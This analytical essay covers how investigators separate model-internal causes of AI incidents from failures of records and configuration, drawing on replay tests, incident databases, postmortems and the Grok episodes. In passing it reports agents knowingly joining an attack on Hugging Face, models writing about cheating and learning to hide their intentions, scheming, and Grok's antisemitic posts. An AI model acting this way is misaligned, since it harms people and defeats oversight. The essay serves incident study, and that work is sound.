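Because a model's answers are usually partly random, a few reruns can mislead. In the invented example, a single rerun under the deployed settings would go well 60% of the time, and three reruns would all go well about 22% of the time. A shop that reran the request once and saw a correct refusal might wrongly conclude it had fixed the problem. Recording the random seed helps but doesn't guarantee the same output, because the way a provider's servers group requests can slightly change the arithmetic.

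Rare failures are harder to reproduce. A failure that occurs once in 1,000 runs can cause a lot of harm in a system that handles millions of requests, but 100 replays would miss it about 90% of the time. Investigators can save effort by restarting the agent just before the harmful step, but this takes everything before that step as given. In Yue's case, a restart after compaction could show what the agent did without the instruction, but not why the summary had left it out.

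If the provider has retired the model, the investigator can only replay the incident on a successor. If the successor never pays the wrong refund, even with the old prompt, the original model may have had a fault that the provider has since fixed, or the successor may just handle bad prompts better. The result can show that a different model would have helped, but not how much the settings contributed to the original failures.

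Outside investigators can have the same problem with a model that still exists. According to Axios, an unreleased research model was the main driver of the Hugging Face break-in. A reader commenting on the forum copy of METR's report, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, objected that the investigators had no access to the model responsible for most of the activity. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants future investigators to be able to run the models involved.

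Missing inputs are sometimes less serious. If the investigator knows roughly what a lost document contained, they can write several plausible versions and run the test with each. If the settings account for around 90% of failures with every version, the exact text hardly matters. If they account for 90% with one version and 20% with another, the verdict has to be "undecided".

### Examining the model

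Once a replay shows that a behaviour persists under the intended settings, the investigator can count it as model-internal without knowing how it arises in the network. Examining the network can still help the investigator fix the behaviour and interpret unclear replay results.

The easiest place to start is the chain of thought, the text in which many models reason before acting, because it can reveal things that a list of commands cannot. METR found agents that recognised the attack on Hugging Face as outside their assigned task and joined it anyway, so it is less likely that they simply misunderstood the task. Ezell and colleagues cite tests in which OpenAI's models wrote about cheating before they cheated.

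A model's written reasoning does not always match the process that produced its action. Ezell and colleagues cite evidence that penalising a model for writing about cheating can teach it to hide its intentions. A stated plan that the agent then carries out is fairly good evidence of its aim, but innocent-looking reasoning is much weaker evidence that it had no harmful aim. An investigator can test a suspicious passage by deleting it and letting the model continue from that point many times. If the harmful action is just as common without the passage, the passage was probably not needed to produce it.

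Investigators may also have more text than they can read. METR's investigators had over a thousand very long transcripts and gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable.

Interpretability researchers can sometimes find a pattern of activity inside the network that seems to represent a concept, such as being tested. They can then suppress that pattern and rerun the task. If the model fails less often, the pattern probably contributed to the failures. The reasoning is the same as in the replay test, except that researchers change something inside the model.

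Such results call for caution because the label on a pattern is the researcher's interpretation, and suppressing the pattern may damage other abilities. Ezell and colleagues mention edits to models that unexpectedly lowered their scores on several benchmarks. So a model might stop attacking servers because it has become worse in general. Suppressing an unrelated pattern as a control helps to rule this out. The work also needs access to the weights, which for most leading models only the developer has. For now, interpretability is probably more useful for checking a specific suspicion than for finding the cause of an unexplained incident.

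Neither method shows directly why training produced the behaviour. To find out, METR wants investigators to be able to search the training data for similar episodes and, ideally, to run ablation tests, which retrain the model without part of the data to see whether the behaviour changes. Ablation tests would give the strongest evidence of a cause in training, but fully retraining a leading model for one investigation would be extremely expensive.

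### What missing records do to the count

Suppose the shop has lost the prompt it was using on the day of the refund. The investigator can still run the intended settings and see 4 failures in 100. This shows that the model sometimes pays wrong refunds when everything around it is right, but not that this happened here. The investigator also cannot calculate how much the deployed settings contributed without knowing their failure rate, so the coder has to mark both causes as undecided. The lost prompt does not count as a record failure because, as far as anyone knows, its loss only prevented an explanation.

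An operator with incomplete records is probably more likely to find a fault in its settings than in the model, even if both contributed. A single settings file may show that a permission was too broad, whereas showing a cause inside the model takes the right model version, the full input and many runs. Reports from users tend to have the opposite bias, because users see what the agent did and usually know nothing about its settings.

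### What the law requires companies to keep and report

Laws on logging and incident reports could reduce the number of undecided cases, though many of the relevant duties have not started. In July 2026 the EU postponed much of its AI Act through an amending regulation, which EUR-Lex publishes. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) gives the dates for the two US state laws. As of December 2026, the position is as follows:

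| Provision | Main duty | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 12 | High-risk systems must be able to log events automatically | 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and policing; 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices |
| EU AI Act, Article 19 | Providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months | Same dates as Article 12 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems must report serious incidents | Disputed: 2 August 2026, or the same dates as Article 12 |
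| EU general-purpose AI code | Signatories must report serious incidents with a root cause analysis | Underlying duties since August 2025; enforcement powers since August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |

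The logging duties will start even later for the many high-risk systems already on the market when the rules begin. These will be exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

Sidhu and colleagues explain that Article 73 gives a provider 2 days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days to report a death and 15 days to report other serious incidents. In the European Commission's draft form, the provider describes what went wrong and the likely cause, then gives the definitive root cause in a final report.

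Sources disagree on the starting date because Article 73 is outside the part of the Act that the EU postponed. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* therefore lists the duty as applying since August 2026 to AI in certain regulated products, while Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, gives the later dates. The bank's reading seems more workable, because the postponed rules include those that define a high-risk system, and a duty on providers of such systems is hard to enforce before those rules apply.

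The general-purpose AI code contains the strongest requirement to explain causes. Developers of the most advanced models can choose to follow it to meet their duties under the Act. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* confirms that these duties are already in force. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), the first report is due within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, with updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of the incident being resolved. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* states that signatories must keep these reports for at least five years and detailed records of their safety work for at least ten.

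The code also requires signatories to track relevant information before they learn of an incident, because by then it may be "lost, overwritten, or fragmented". However, the people who led the drafting say in a statement in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* that they assumed only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties, which would leave out the shop with the refund agent.

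OpenAI told the EU's AI Office about the Hugging Face break-in, but *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) warns that future incidents may fall outside the reporting rules.

The state laws are less useful for finding causes. SB 53 requires a report to include only the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use of a model, so a developer could comply without investigating the cause. The reporting deadline shortens to 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The RAISE Act uses the same definition of a critical safety incident as SB 53.

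None of these provisions expressly requires a developer to keep a retired model runnable, so a company could keep every log and still be unable to run a replay two years later. The AI Office can now order the operators it supervises to retain data and give access to their AI systems. Such an order could preserve the evidence for a replay if the Office learns of the incident before the developer retires the model.

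## What AI incident databases show about causes

A replay test needs logs and access to the model, so investigators can run one on only a few incidents. Researchers studying how common each cause is have mostly used public databases, which cover thousands of incidents in much less detail. Apart from registries limited to AI agents, the main ones are the AI Incident Database, the OECD's monitor, the AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) repository and MIT's AI Incident Tracker.

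To help show whether incidents come from missing records or model behaviour, a database has to separate causes that look the same from outside. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists a report that Waymo robotaxis entered closed freeway construction zones in Arizona and California. The same behaviour could have come from a record failure, such as cars using an old map because nobody tracked which version was current, or from a model-internal cause, such as the driving model failing to recognise the barriers.

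### How the four databases collect and code incidents

Anyone can submit news articles or other public documents to the AI Incident Database. Its editors review the submissions and group those about the same event into one numbered entry. Entry numbers had reached 1618 by the end of July 2026.

The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the monitor's automated process. A news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models sort the events that mention AI into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. Another model then fills in details, such as the type of harm, from three of the articles.

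In early November 2026 the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* held about 18,712 incidents and hazards. This total is inflated because the models select entries too broadly. One entry concerns Poland's purchase of military drones. Another classifies an AI-guided injection into a mouse's brain as an incident, although its summary mentions no harm. The monitor also has separate entries for a theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance and for Elon Musk's comments on the theft.

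AIAAIC is smaller, with over 2,000 incidents according to *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, and people review its entries by hand. MIT's tracker applies a language model to the reports in the AI Incident Database, so adding their totals together would count the same incidents twice. The MIT AI Risk Repository, which publishes the tracker, reports that agreement between the model and expert consensus is about as high as agreement between two experts.

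| Database | Size | Source of incidents | What the codes cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Entries numbered up to 1618 (July 2026) | Public submissions that editors review | Harms, technical failures and risks, in three separate schemes |
| OECD monitor | About 18,712 incidents and hazards (November 2026) | Automatic search of world news | Harm type, industry, people affected, task, level of autonomy |
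| AIAAIC repository | Over 2,000 incidents | Public reports that people review | Mainly harms |
| MIT tracker | Same incidents as the AI Incident Database | AI Incident Database | Main cause (AI or human), intent, timing, risk domain, severity |

The AI Incident Database's coding schemes, the OECD's entries and MIT's codes have no field for the model version, the provenance of the data or the configuration in use. AIAAIC's taxonomy classifies harms, so it doesn't record these details either.

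Causes of this kind sometimes appear in an entry's free text. In August 2026 the OECD added an entry on ClarityCheck, a face-search service that had left more than 9 million facial images open to the public because of a misconfiguration. A researcher could find the misconfiguration by reading the summary, but not by filtering entries by cause. The AI Incident Database might not include such a case, because its editors exclude leaks unless an AI component caused them.

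Official reporting forms would collect more detail. Sidhu and colleagues note that the European Commission's draft form for serious incidents includes fields for software and firmware versions. The OECD also plans to accept direct submissions under a common reporting framework that lets reporters describe failures in the data, the model or the wider system. If companies fill in these fields honestly and the results become public, future counts of causes could be much better than any that exist today.

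### A scheme for technical causes

The AI Incident Database hosts three coding schemes. One, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, classifies harm. *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) introduced the scheme's framework, which separates tangible harm, such as an injury, from intangible harm, such as a violation of rights. The scheme can show who was harmed and how, but not why the system failed.

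The Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy, which dates from 2022, is the scheme that deals most directly with technical causes. An annotator works from published reports and marks how certain each label is. As the AI Incident Database's *GMF* page explains, a "known" failure almost certainly contributed and a "potential" failure probably did. The annotator can attach the passage that supports each label and explain the choice. These are the commonest labels:

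| Known failure | Incidents | Potential failure | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalisation failure | 68 | Limited dataset | 26 |
| Unsafe exposure or access | 47 | Distributional bias | 25 |
| Lack of transparency | 42 | Generalisation failure | 24 |
| Distributional bias | 39 | Incomplete data attribute capture | 20 |
| Misinformation generation hazard | 36 | Underfitting | 15 |

A generalisation failure means the system did badly on inputs unlike its training data. Distributional bias comes from data that represents some groups or situations poorly, and underfitting means the model did not learn the pattern in the data well enough.

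Paeth, Atherton and colleagues reported in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* that, of the more than 750 incidents then in the database, 188 had labels under this scheme and 214 had labels under CSET's. The five known failures in the table add up to 232, so if the coded total is still close to 188, many incidents have more than one label.

Most of the labels describe what a model learned or failed to learn. This is weaker evidence that the model is usually at fault than it seems, because an annotator who has only press reports usually sees a bad output and has to infer the rest. If a newspaper had covered the company whose search index no longer matched its queries, it would have reported that a chatbot gave wrong answers for nine days. An annotator would probably have chosen a label about misinformation, and the entry would not have mentioned the mismatched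 versions.

No label in the table specifically covers versions or configuration. "Unsafe exposure or access" is probably the closest to an operational failure, since it could include a system with too many permissions. "Lack of transparency" could include missing documentation, but it could equally describe a model whose decisions outsiders can't understand.

The coded incidents are also a poor guide to current systems. The most common purpose of the systems involved is autonomous driving, with 37 incidents, followed by face recognition with 24. Chatbots account for only 18. The most common technology is visual object detection. An agent with a system prompt, a harness and a set of permissions can fail in ways that a face-recognition camera can't, and these labels provide little evidence of how often that happens.

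### What the MIT codes count

The AI Incident Database's *MIT* page gives MIT's codes for 988 incidents. The main cause was AI in 699 (71%), a human in 281 (28%), and something else or unclear in the remaining 8.

In the 71% figure, "AI" means that the harm arose from something the AI system did. This category does not separate the model from the data, settings and software around it, so the chatbot with the mismatched index would count as AI. The figure is therefore not strong evidence against the model. The "human" category is also a poor measure of operational failure, because it includes people who misuse a system as well as engineers who choose poor training data.

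MIT has a subcategory for AI that pursues its own goals in conflict with human goals or values. It is not among the five most common subcategories. Its domain, "AI system safety, failures, and limitations", contains 261 incidents, and 253 of those fall under "Lack of capability or robustness". That leaves at most 8 of the 988 incidents, or 0.8%, for conflicting goals and three other subcategories combined.

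The incident codes don't establish that misaligned goals cause less than 1% of harm. A journalist who learns that an agent deleted someone's files often can't tell whether it misunderstood, malfunctioned or disobeyed, and someone classifying the incident could put any of these under lack of robustness. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) argue that current incident monitoring is not effective at finding real cases of scheming, which they define as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals. However, the codes also don't support the claim that such goals already cause much of the harm in the news.

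The 0.8% ceiling applies only to failures caused by conflicting goals, not to all model-internal causes. A driving model that can't recognise a barrier, for example, has no conflicting goal, but its failure still comes from what it learned. Many of the 253 robustness incidents may be of this kind, as may some of the 219 under discrimination and toxicity and the 109 under misinformation, but the codes don't show how many.

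The figures on intent make the "AI" category look even broader. MIT's codes classify 416 incidents as intentional, but only 281 as mainly caused by a human. Even if all 281 were intentional, along with the 8 whose main cause is unclear, at least 127 intentional incidents would have AI as their main cause. Systems with hostile goals of their own can explain at most 8 of these. In most of the others, a person probably meant to do harm and the AI produced the means, such as a faked video, or a developer built the system to behave that way.

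### How deepfakes and fraud change the shares

An edition of the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* with fuller percentages counted 426 incidents under malicious actors, or 35% of the total. This implies about 1,200 incidents, so it probably came after the set of 988. Comparing the two shows what happened as the database grew:

| Category | Set of 988 | Set of about 1,200 |
|---|---|---|
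| Malicious actors and misuse | 283 (29%) | 426 (35%) |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 261 (26%) | About 270 (22%) |
| Intentional | 416 (42%) | About 620 (51%) |

System failures' share of incidents fell by four percentage points, while their number hardly changed. If the coding method stayed the same, new cases of misuse explain most of the fall. Of the 426 malicious incidents, 329 involved fraud, scams or targeted manipulation. Malicious actors accounted for 57% of incidents from 2025. MIT's current overview still describes about half of all incidents as intentional, and the most common purpose of the systems involved is making deepfake videos.

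A study that allowed several causes per incident also found a lot of misuse. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, took 499 generative AI incidents from the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC. Two researchers coded them by hand and discussed every disagreement:

| Type of failure | Incidents | Share of 499 | Main examples |
|---|---|---|---|
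| Use | 301 | 60% | Malicious use (198); undisclosed or unwelcome use (80) |
| Development and evaluation | 118 | 24% | Hallucination (56); failure to meet users' expectations (36) |
| Design | 112 | 22% | Problematic data collection and use (86) |
| Release | 9 | 2% | Uses that the developer did not anticipate (6) |

Removing the malicious incidents would leave 301. If none of the removed incidents were development failures, the share of development failures would rise from 24% to 39%. The true figure is probably a little lower, since some attackers exploit weaknesses in a model. Including scams therefore makes the model appear to be at fault much less often.

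It makes sense to report the scams separately when comparing model research with record-keeping. Better version records would have done almost nothing to stop a fraudster with a cloned voice. A model that refused the request might have stopped some of the scams, but Li and colleagues found that whenever the tool behind fake nude images had been identified, it was built on an open-source model. One company's safety training would do little about those tools.

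Li and colleagues have no category for faults in running a system after release, such as an untracked version or a wrong setting. Their closest category to a record failure is problematic data collection, which mostly covers developers who gathered people's data without consent. These cases concern provenance, but a developer can keep perfect records of data it had no right to take, so the 86 incidents are not a count of record failures.

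The study is more informative about the model. In nearly all the incidents where hallucination harmed people's rights, someone had presented false AI-generated information in court. Li and colleagues coded these incidents as both hallucination and improper use, because the user should have checked the text. They judged that the harm required both. Language models are well known to invent citations even when the rest of the system works, so a cause within the model probably contributed to most of these cases.

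Some patterns in the databases reflect how their compilers look for incidents. Atherton grouped by theme the 148 entries that the AI Incident Database added between May and July 2026. Scams, political influence and sexual imagery made up 64 of them (43%), while incidents involving agents and cybersecurity made up 11. But 14 of the 25 political entries concern Kosovo, because Atherton had noticed reports of faked election videos there and searched for earlier ones. Atherton warns against reading such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs.

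The OECD's automatic search avoids this problem but relies on news coverage. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts reports into 14 themes and finds that some themes make up a growing share of coverage and others a declining share. A theme can therefore become more common in the OECD's monitor because journalists have become more interested in it.

### Technical details that journalists rarely have

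Incident reports seldom explain why a system failed, which makes reporting bias matter more. Paeth and colleagues, who helped to build and edit the AI Incident Database, write that facts such as the exact model weights or the system's configuration are often unavailable to editors. Some can never be recovered because the operator's logs were incomplete or destroyed. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Although the case is well known, it is unclear when the faulty parts of the system came into use. A dated change log might have settled that, but its absence doesn't show that better records would have protected the families.

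Companies could fill some of the gaps by explaining their own failures. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) examined 962 incidents and 4,743 related reports in the AI Incident Database. Only 48 incidents (5%) had an official response from an organisation or person allegedly responsible. A response only has to acknowledge the incident to count, so probably even fewer explain a cause.

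Explanations are also unlikely to be missing at random. Richards and colleagues found little or no formal response to many incidents in which a large technology company had both built and deployed the system, although these companies are the most likely to hold the logs. The study also found tentative signs that organisations that suffered harm received more substantive responses than individual users did, so causes may be better documented when the victim is an organisation.

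For *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025) analysed interviews with 16 developers who build software on existing models, surveyed 86 more practitioners, and compared the concerns they heard with 874 entries in the AI Incident Database. The concerns fell into three groups: data, model behaviour, and misuse or exploitation.

This comparison can show whether developers worry about the right things. It is less useful for estimating what share of failures are operational, because Gao and colleagues define a failure as unintended, incorrect or unsafe behaviour by an AI component, which makes the component the focus of every incident before coding begins. The developers also said poor documentation makes failures harder to prevent. This is decent evidence that records are often bad, but it doesn't show how often bad records lead to harm.

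The largest of these studies, *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, is about what happened after incidents. It started with 9,705 entries from the AI Incident Database, AIAAIC and the OECD, each represented by one news article. A language model then classified the responses in 6,893 of them. Between 37% and 42% of the labels, depending on the database, fell into four types that the researchers had added to an existing list: restrictions or corrections, legal action, financial measures, and avoidance or denial.

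The response to an incident is a weak clue to its cause. A company may withdraw a chatbot because the model behaves badly or because someone deployed the wrong prompt, and customers may sue in either case. A denial is even less informative, since a company may deny responsibility whether or not it is at fault. This collection is therefore of almost no use for estimating causes, despite its size.

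Counting incidents by cause establishes little when most causes are unknown. Suppose, for example, that 50 of 1,000 incidents have a well-documented explanation, and that a missing or wrong record contributed to 10 of those. Record failures then contributed to at least 1% of the incidents, but they could have contributed to as many as 96%, because any of the 950 unexplained incidents might also have involved one.

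Applying the 20% figure from the explained incidents to all the incidents assumes that the other 950 are similar, which is doubtful because companies choose which failures to explain. It would be worse to treat missing information as evidence, by counting the 950 as model failures because no report mentioned a record, or as record failures because nobody could reconstruct what happened.

Public reports may undercount both kinds of cause. Li and colleagues suspect that these reports understate problems with data and safeguards, partly because companies have little reason to publish what they find during development and testing. Shaffer Shane and colleagues think that the same reports miss scheming. Either kind could be much more common than the databases indicate, and the data don't show which is undercounted more.

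People who deliberately misuse AI account for roughly 30% to 40% of the incidents that reach the press across the full collections, and more among recent cases. Learned behaviour contributed to at least some of the rest, most clearly the invented court citations. None of the four databases measures how often a missing or wrong record contributed, so they can't show whether record failures are common or rare.

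## What operators found when AI services failed

The engineers who run an AI system usually know which model version and settings it was using when it failed, which journalists seldom do. After a serious failure, they can read the logs, work out what went wrong and write it up. Researchers have used such write-ups to count the causes of hundreds of failures in AI services. Some companies have also published postmortems on chatbots that suddenly began to behave badly.

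The researchers classified most failures as having causes outside the model. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of the researchers had no category for failures caused by what a model had learned.

### What the counts found

The oldest figures come from Google. In *How ML Breaks*, Papasian and Underwood (2020) studied outages of one of the company's largest machine-learning pipelines, which keeps training models on new data. They asked whether each outage was related to machine learning and, separately, to distributed computing, in which many machines share the work. McGlohon reported the results in a 2021 conference talk, *Demystifying ML in Production*. Across 15 years of postmortems, 30% of the outages were "inherent to ML" and 40% were "inherent to distributed systems".

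These figures can overlap because an outage can count in both. The share of outages that were neither machine-learning nor distributed ranges from 30%, if no outage was both, to 60%, if every machine-learning outage was also a distributed one. McGlohon lists the usual causes as releases that weren't tested properly, overloaded servers, and systems that interact in unexpected ways, which would all be familiar to people who run large websites.

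Three more recent studies cover generative AI. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examines Microsoft's services, which include access to OpenAI's GPT models, from June 2020 to February 2024. It classifies high-severity incidents that had a detailed root cause analysis, but gives only percentages because of company policy. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*, by three Microsoft engineers, covers 156 high-severity incidents from April to June 2025 in a service that runs models for customers.

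Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing*, studied people who run open models on their own machines. They began with 5,302 issues that users had posted on the GitHub pages of three model families (DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen) and narrowed them to 705 confirmed failures. All three studies gave each failure a single cause:

| Study | Failures | Causes, as a share of the failures |
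|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Number withheld | Infrastructure 27.2%; configuration 24.5%; code bugs 21.5%; customers' use of the service 14.1%; operators' errors 12.7% |
| *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* | 156 | Inference engine 60%; infrastructure 20%; model configuration 16%; operations 4% |
| Yu and colleagues | 705 | Environment and infrastructure 45.4%; users' configuration 25.7%; software defects 14.3%; data and input files 11.8%; unknown 2.8% |

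The inference engine is the software that loads a model's weights and runs the model for each request. Its failures were mostly timeouts and servers running out of resources, so the 60% does not measure bad model behaviour.

Yu and colleagues give the share for environment and infrastructure as 45.7%, although 320 of 705 is 45.4%. Paul and Nandy repeat the 45.7% figure and contrast these failures with "model defects", but the original data can't support that contrast.

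### Why learned behaviour is missing from the counts

In 239 of the 705 failures that Yu and colleagues studied, the model ran but its output was wrong or its fine-tuning went badly. These included 94 reports of meaningless text, 46 of endless repetition and 15 of a model not following instructions. The researchers attributed all 239 to the user's environment, settings, files or software. They are probably right about many of them. For example, a fault in the tokenizer, which turns text into the units a model reads, can easily produce nonsense. But they had no category for a model that ignored an instruction because of its training, so their classification could hardly have contradicted their conclusion that the main reliability problems do not come from flaws in the models themselves.

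The choice of GitHub also affected the result. Someone who can't get a model to start has a good reason to post on its GitHub page, and 61% of the failures were crashes. Bad medical advice from a product built on the same model is less likely to be reported there, because the person who received it probably doesn't know the page exists.

The inference study has a similar gap because all 156 incidents have an error code, which a server sends when it can't complete a request. When a model confidently gives a dangerous answer, the server has completed the request, so the incident would not normally appear in this data.

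Bad output was the main symptom in 14.5% of the incidents Chen and colleagues studied, made up of low-quality responses (10.7%) and faulty content filters (3.8%). They attributed these incidents to the same five causes as all the others. This is convincing in some cases, since a faulty chip can turn a model's output into gibberish. But when customers' "wrong usage" led to unexpected content, engineers sometimes told them to change their prompts or switch to a stable model. If switching models solves the problem, the original model may have been part of the cause.

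Google's 30% is not a figure for learned behaviour either, because some failures unique to machine-learning systems are operational. McGlohon describes pipelines that stop delivering new models, so that predictions gradually get worse.

How companies divide work may also keep model behaviour out of the data. In *SRE for ML*, a talk about ten years of running machine-learning systems at Google, Underwood (2021) said it was unresolved whether model developers or reliability engineers should handle problems with model quality. Where developers handle them, complaints about a model's answers may never reach the incident reports that researchers count. Underwood also thought that quality problems in stable models often come from the surrounding systems, such as stalled pipelines or serving settings. That is plausible for models that choose which adverts to show, which Google's team started with,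 but a chatbot can go wrong in many more ways.

Paul and Nandy leave more room for the model. They took 97 incidents from open-source projects and 53 from companies, all in systems with at least two AI components, and sorted them by where the failure began:

| Where the failure began | Incidents | Most common failure modes, as a share of all 150 |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval (finding documents) | 38 | Stale search index 10.7%; questions unlike the stored documents 7.3%; planted text 4.0% |
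| Generation (writing the answer) | 31 | Hallucination from poor documents 8.0%; changed output format 5.3%; bypassed safety rules 4.0% |
| Tools | 29 | Slow tool that holds up other parts 6.7%; changed data format 5.3%; escalated permissions 4.0% |
| Orchestration (coordinating the steps) | 28 | Endless retries 6.0%; agents starved of resources 5.3%; build-up of failed tasks 4.0% |
| Integration (passing data between parts) | 24 | Wrong data type 5.3%; mismatched text encoding 4.7%; exhausted rate limits 3.3% |

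Generation accounts for 21% of the incidents, but that figure is a poor estimate of how often the model was a cause. The most common failure in that group is hallucination from poor documents, as with the search index that no longer matched its queries, and better documents would often have prevented it. A model may also have contributed to failures that began elsewhere, for instance by repeatedly calling a broken tool. The sample also leaves out any system with only one AI component, such as a simple chatbot that gives harmful advice.

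### Which failures might involve a record

None of these researchers coded whether a record was missing, wrong or unread. Their subcategories do show where record failures are most likely to be:

| Study | Likeliest subcategories | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Configuration issues and operators' errors | 37% |
| Yu and colleagues | Incompatible versions of libraries, inference frameworks and GPU software | 26% |
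| *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* | Model configuration and misconfigured deployment templates | About 21% |
| Paul and Nandy | Stale indexes and changed tool formats | 16% |

Only some of the failures in each row would pass the test for a record failure. In Chen and colleagues' data, operators' errors include using expired credentials, which checking a list of expiry dates could have prevented. Configuration issues include components that rely on a setting removed in the latest version, which a version record could also have prevented. But they also include a case where an engineer set up far too few copies of a model during maintenance. An accurate record of the settings would probably not have stopped that mistake.

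The version mismatches in Yu and colleagues' data are better candidates for record failures. A single wrong library version could crash a model, stall its training or make it several times slower. Most of these failures should disappear if the publisher lists the versions that work and the user checks the list. They would still count as record failures if the list existed but nobody read it.

Records could also have shortened some failures that they would not have prevented. In one of Paul and Nandy's cases, engineers rebuilt a search index in a way that changed the scaling of its embeddings, and about 40% of the top search results became irrelevant. The system's F1 score, a measure of answer quality that runs from 0 to 1, fell from 0.82 to 0.59. Nobody noticed for eleven days. A dated log of the rebuild would have helped the engineers identify the likely cause, but only once they knew that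 something was wrong. They needed to monitor the answers to find that out, so inadequate monitoring accounts for most of the eleven days.

The table's 16% to 37% is therefore the share of failures worth checking for a missing record. The share in which a record determined the outcome is probably well below 37%, but nobody has measured it.

### Whether an outage is a harm

Ordinary software is a useful baseline because it has no learned behaviour. For a bachelor's thesis, *Understanding Software Failures Through Incident Report Analysis*, Aldea (2025) collected 348 public incident reports, mostly from 2022, and analysed the 301 that were not planned maintenance. The shares below are approximate because a language model labelled the reports, with just over 80% accuracy on a sample of 34 that Aldea had labelled by hand. Code defects caused 28% of the incidents and a lack of capacity caused 26%.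 Changes to the software triggered 54%, and half of those changes were releases of new code.

The same causes dominate Microsoft's AI incidents. Most of the incidents counted in the AI studies are therefore probably ordinary failures of a large online service. A payment system at Microsoft would also have timeouts, broken servers and badly configured releases. So the studies provide decent evidence about how to keep an AI service running, but little about why AI harms people.

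Many of these failures would not count as AI incidents, because there is no sign that they harmed anyone. Of the 156 inference incidents, 75 needed only monitoring, and 150 affected only one endpoint (an address customers send requests to). The crashes in Yu and colleagues' data mostly stopped a developer from getting a model to run.

An outage can still do harm if people depend on the service or lose money. In one of Paul and Nandy's incidents, a system kept retrying a failed request and ran up $2,400 in fees over a weekend. It makes sense to count outages with evidence of a loss like this, but not those that only made users wait.

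Counting only harmful failures would exclude more crashes than silent failures, because people who see an error message know to look elsewhere but may act on a fluent wrong answer. Automatic monitoring is also worse at finding wrong answers than crashes. In Chen and colleagues' data, people reported 38% of the generative AI incidents, compared with 14% for Microsoft's other cloud services, and the researchers note that users often found the invalid outputs. The rule would probably lower the share of failures due to infrastructure, although some silent failures also start there.

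### Grok's changed and retired instructions

Postmortems on chatbots are more useful here because the failure is in what the system told people. Grok's "white genocide" episode of May 2025 was an operational failure, but probably not one caused by missing records. Someone had changed Grok's prompt to direct it to give a specific response on a political topic. Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* (2025) notes that xAI did not say who had bypassed its review to make the change. The episode was over by the time xAI explained it on 16 May, about two days after the change.

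The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change in February, when Grok briefly censored some sources. If xAI had then made its review impossible to skip, it would probably have prevented the outburst in May. More complete records would have done little, since one person could still have changed the prompt alone.

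It is unclear how much the model contributed. Grok raised the topic in conversations about other things. Either the new prompt included an instruction to do this, or the model applied a narrower instruction too widely. A replay with the same prompt and a different model would help show which happened. The posts exposed many people to inflammatory claims, but there is little evidence that they harmed a particular person.

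The failure in July 2025 was worse, and it followed an update that xAI made late on 7 July to code upstream of its chatbot, Grok. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that the update unexpectedly restored deprecated instructions and was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot. Grok posted antisemitic comments and praised Hitler. Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* (2025) reports that Turkey blocked some of Grok's content after it insulted President Erdogan, and that its comments about Polish politicians led to a complaint to the European Commission.

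Among the chatbot cases, this is the best candidate for a failure of record-keeping. xAI had begun publishing Grok's prompts after the May incident so that the public could check them. If the published version lacked the retired instructions, it was an inaccurate record of what Grok was following. An engineer who compared the approved text with everything sent to the model would probably have seen the difference before the release. Testing Grok's replies would probably have revealed the problem too, so the incident also involved a second operational failure, in testing.

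xAI said that the cause was independent of the underlying language model. That may be true of the event that triggered the posts, but it doesn't show that the model played no part. Elon Musk complained at the time that Grok had been too compliant and too eager to please, which is a description of how the model behaved. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reports that xAI had also told Grok over the 4 July weekend not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims. Czopek concludes that Grok's training, its instructions and the material it draws on all probably contributed.

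A model with firmer limits might have refused to praise Hitler even with the retired instructions. But the public accounts don't show whether Grok would have posted such things under its intended instructions, so the cause remains undecided.

### GPT-4o's flattering update

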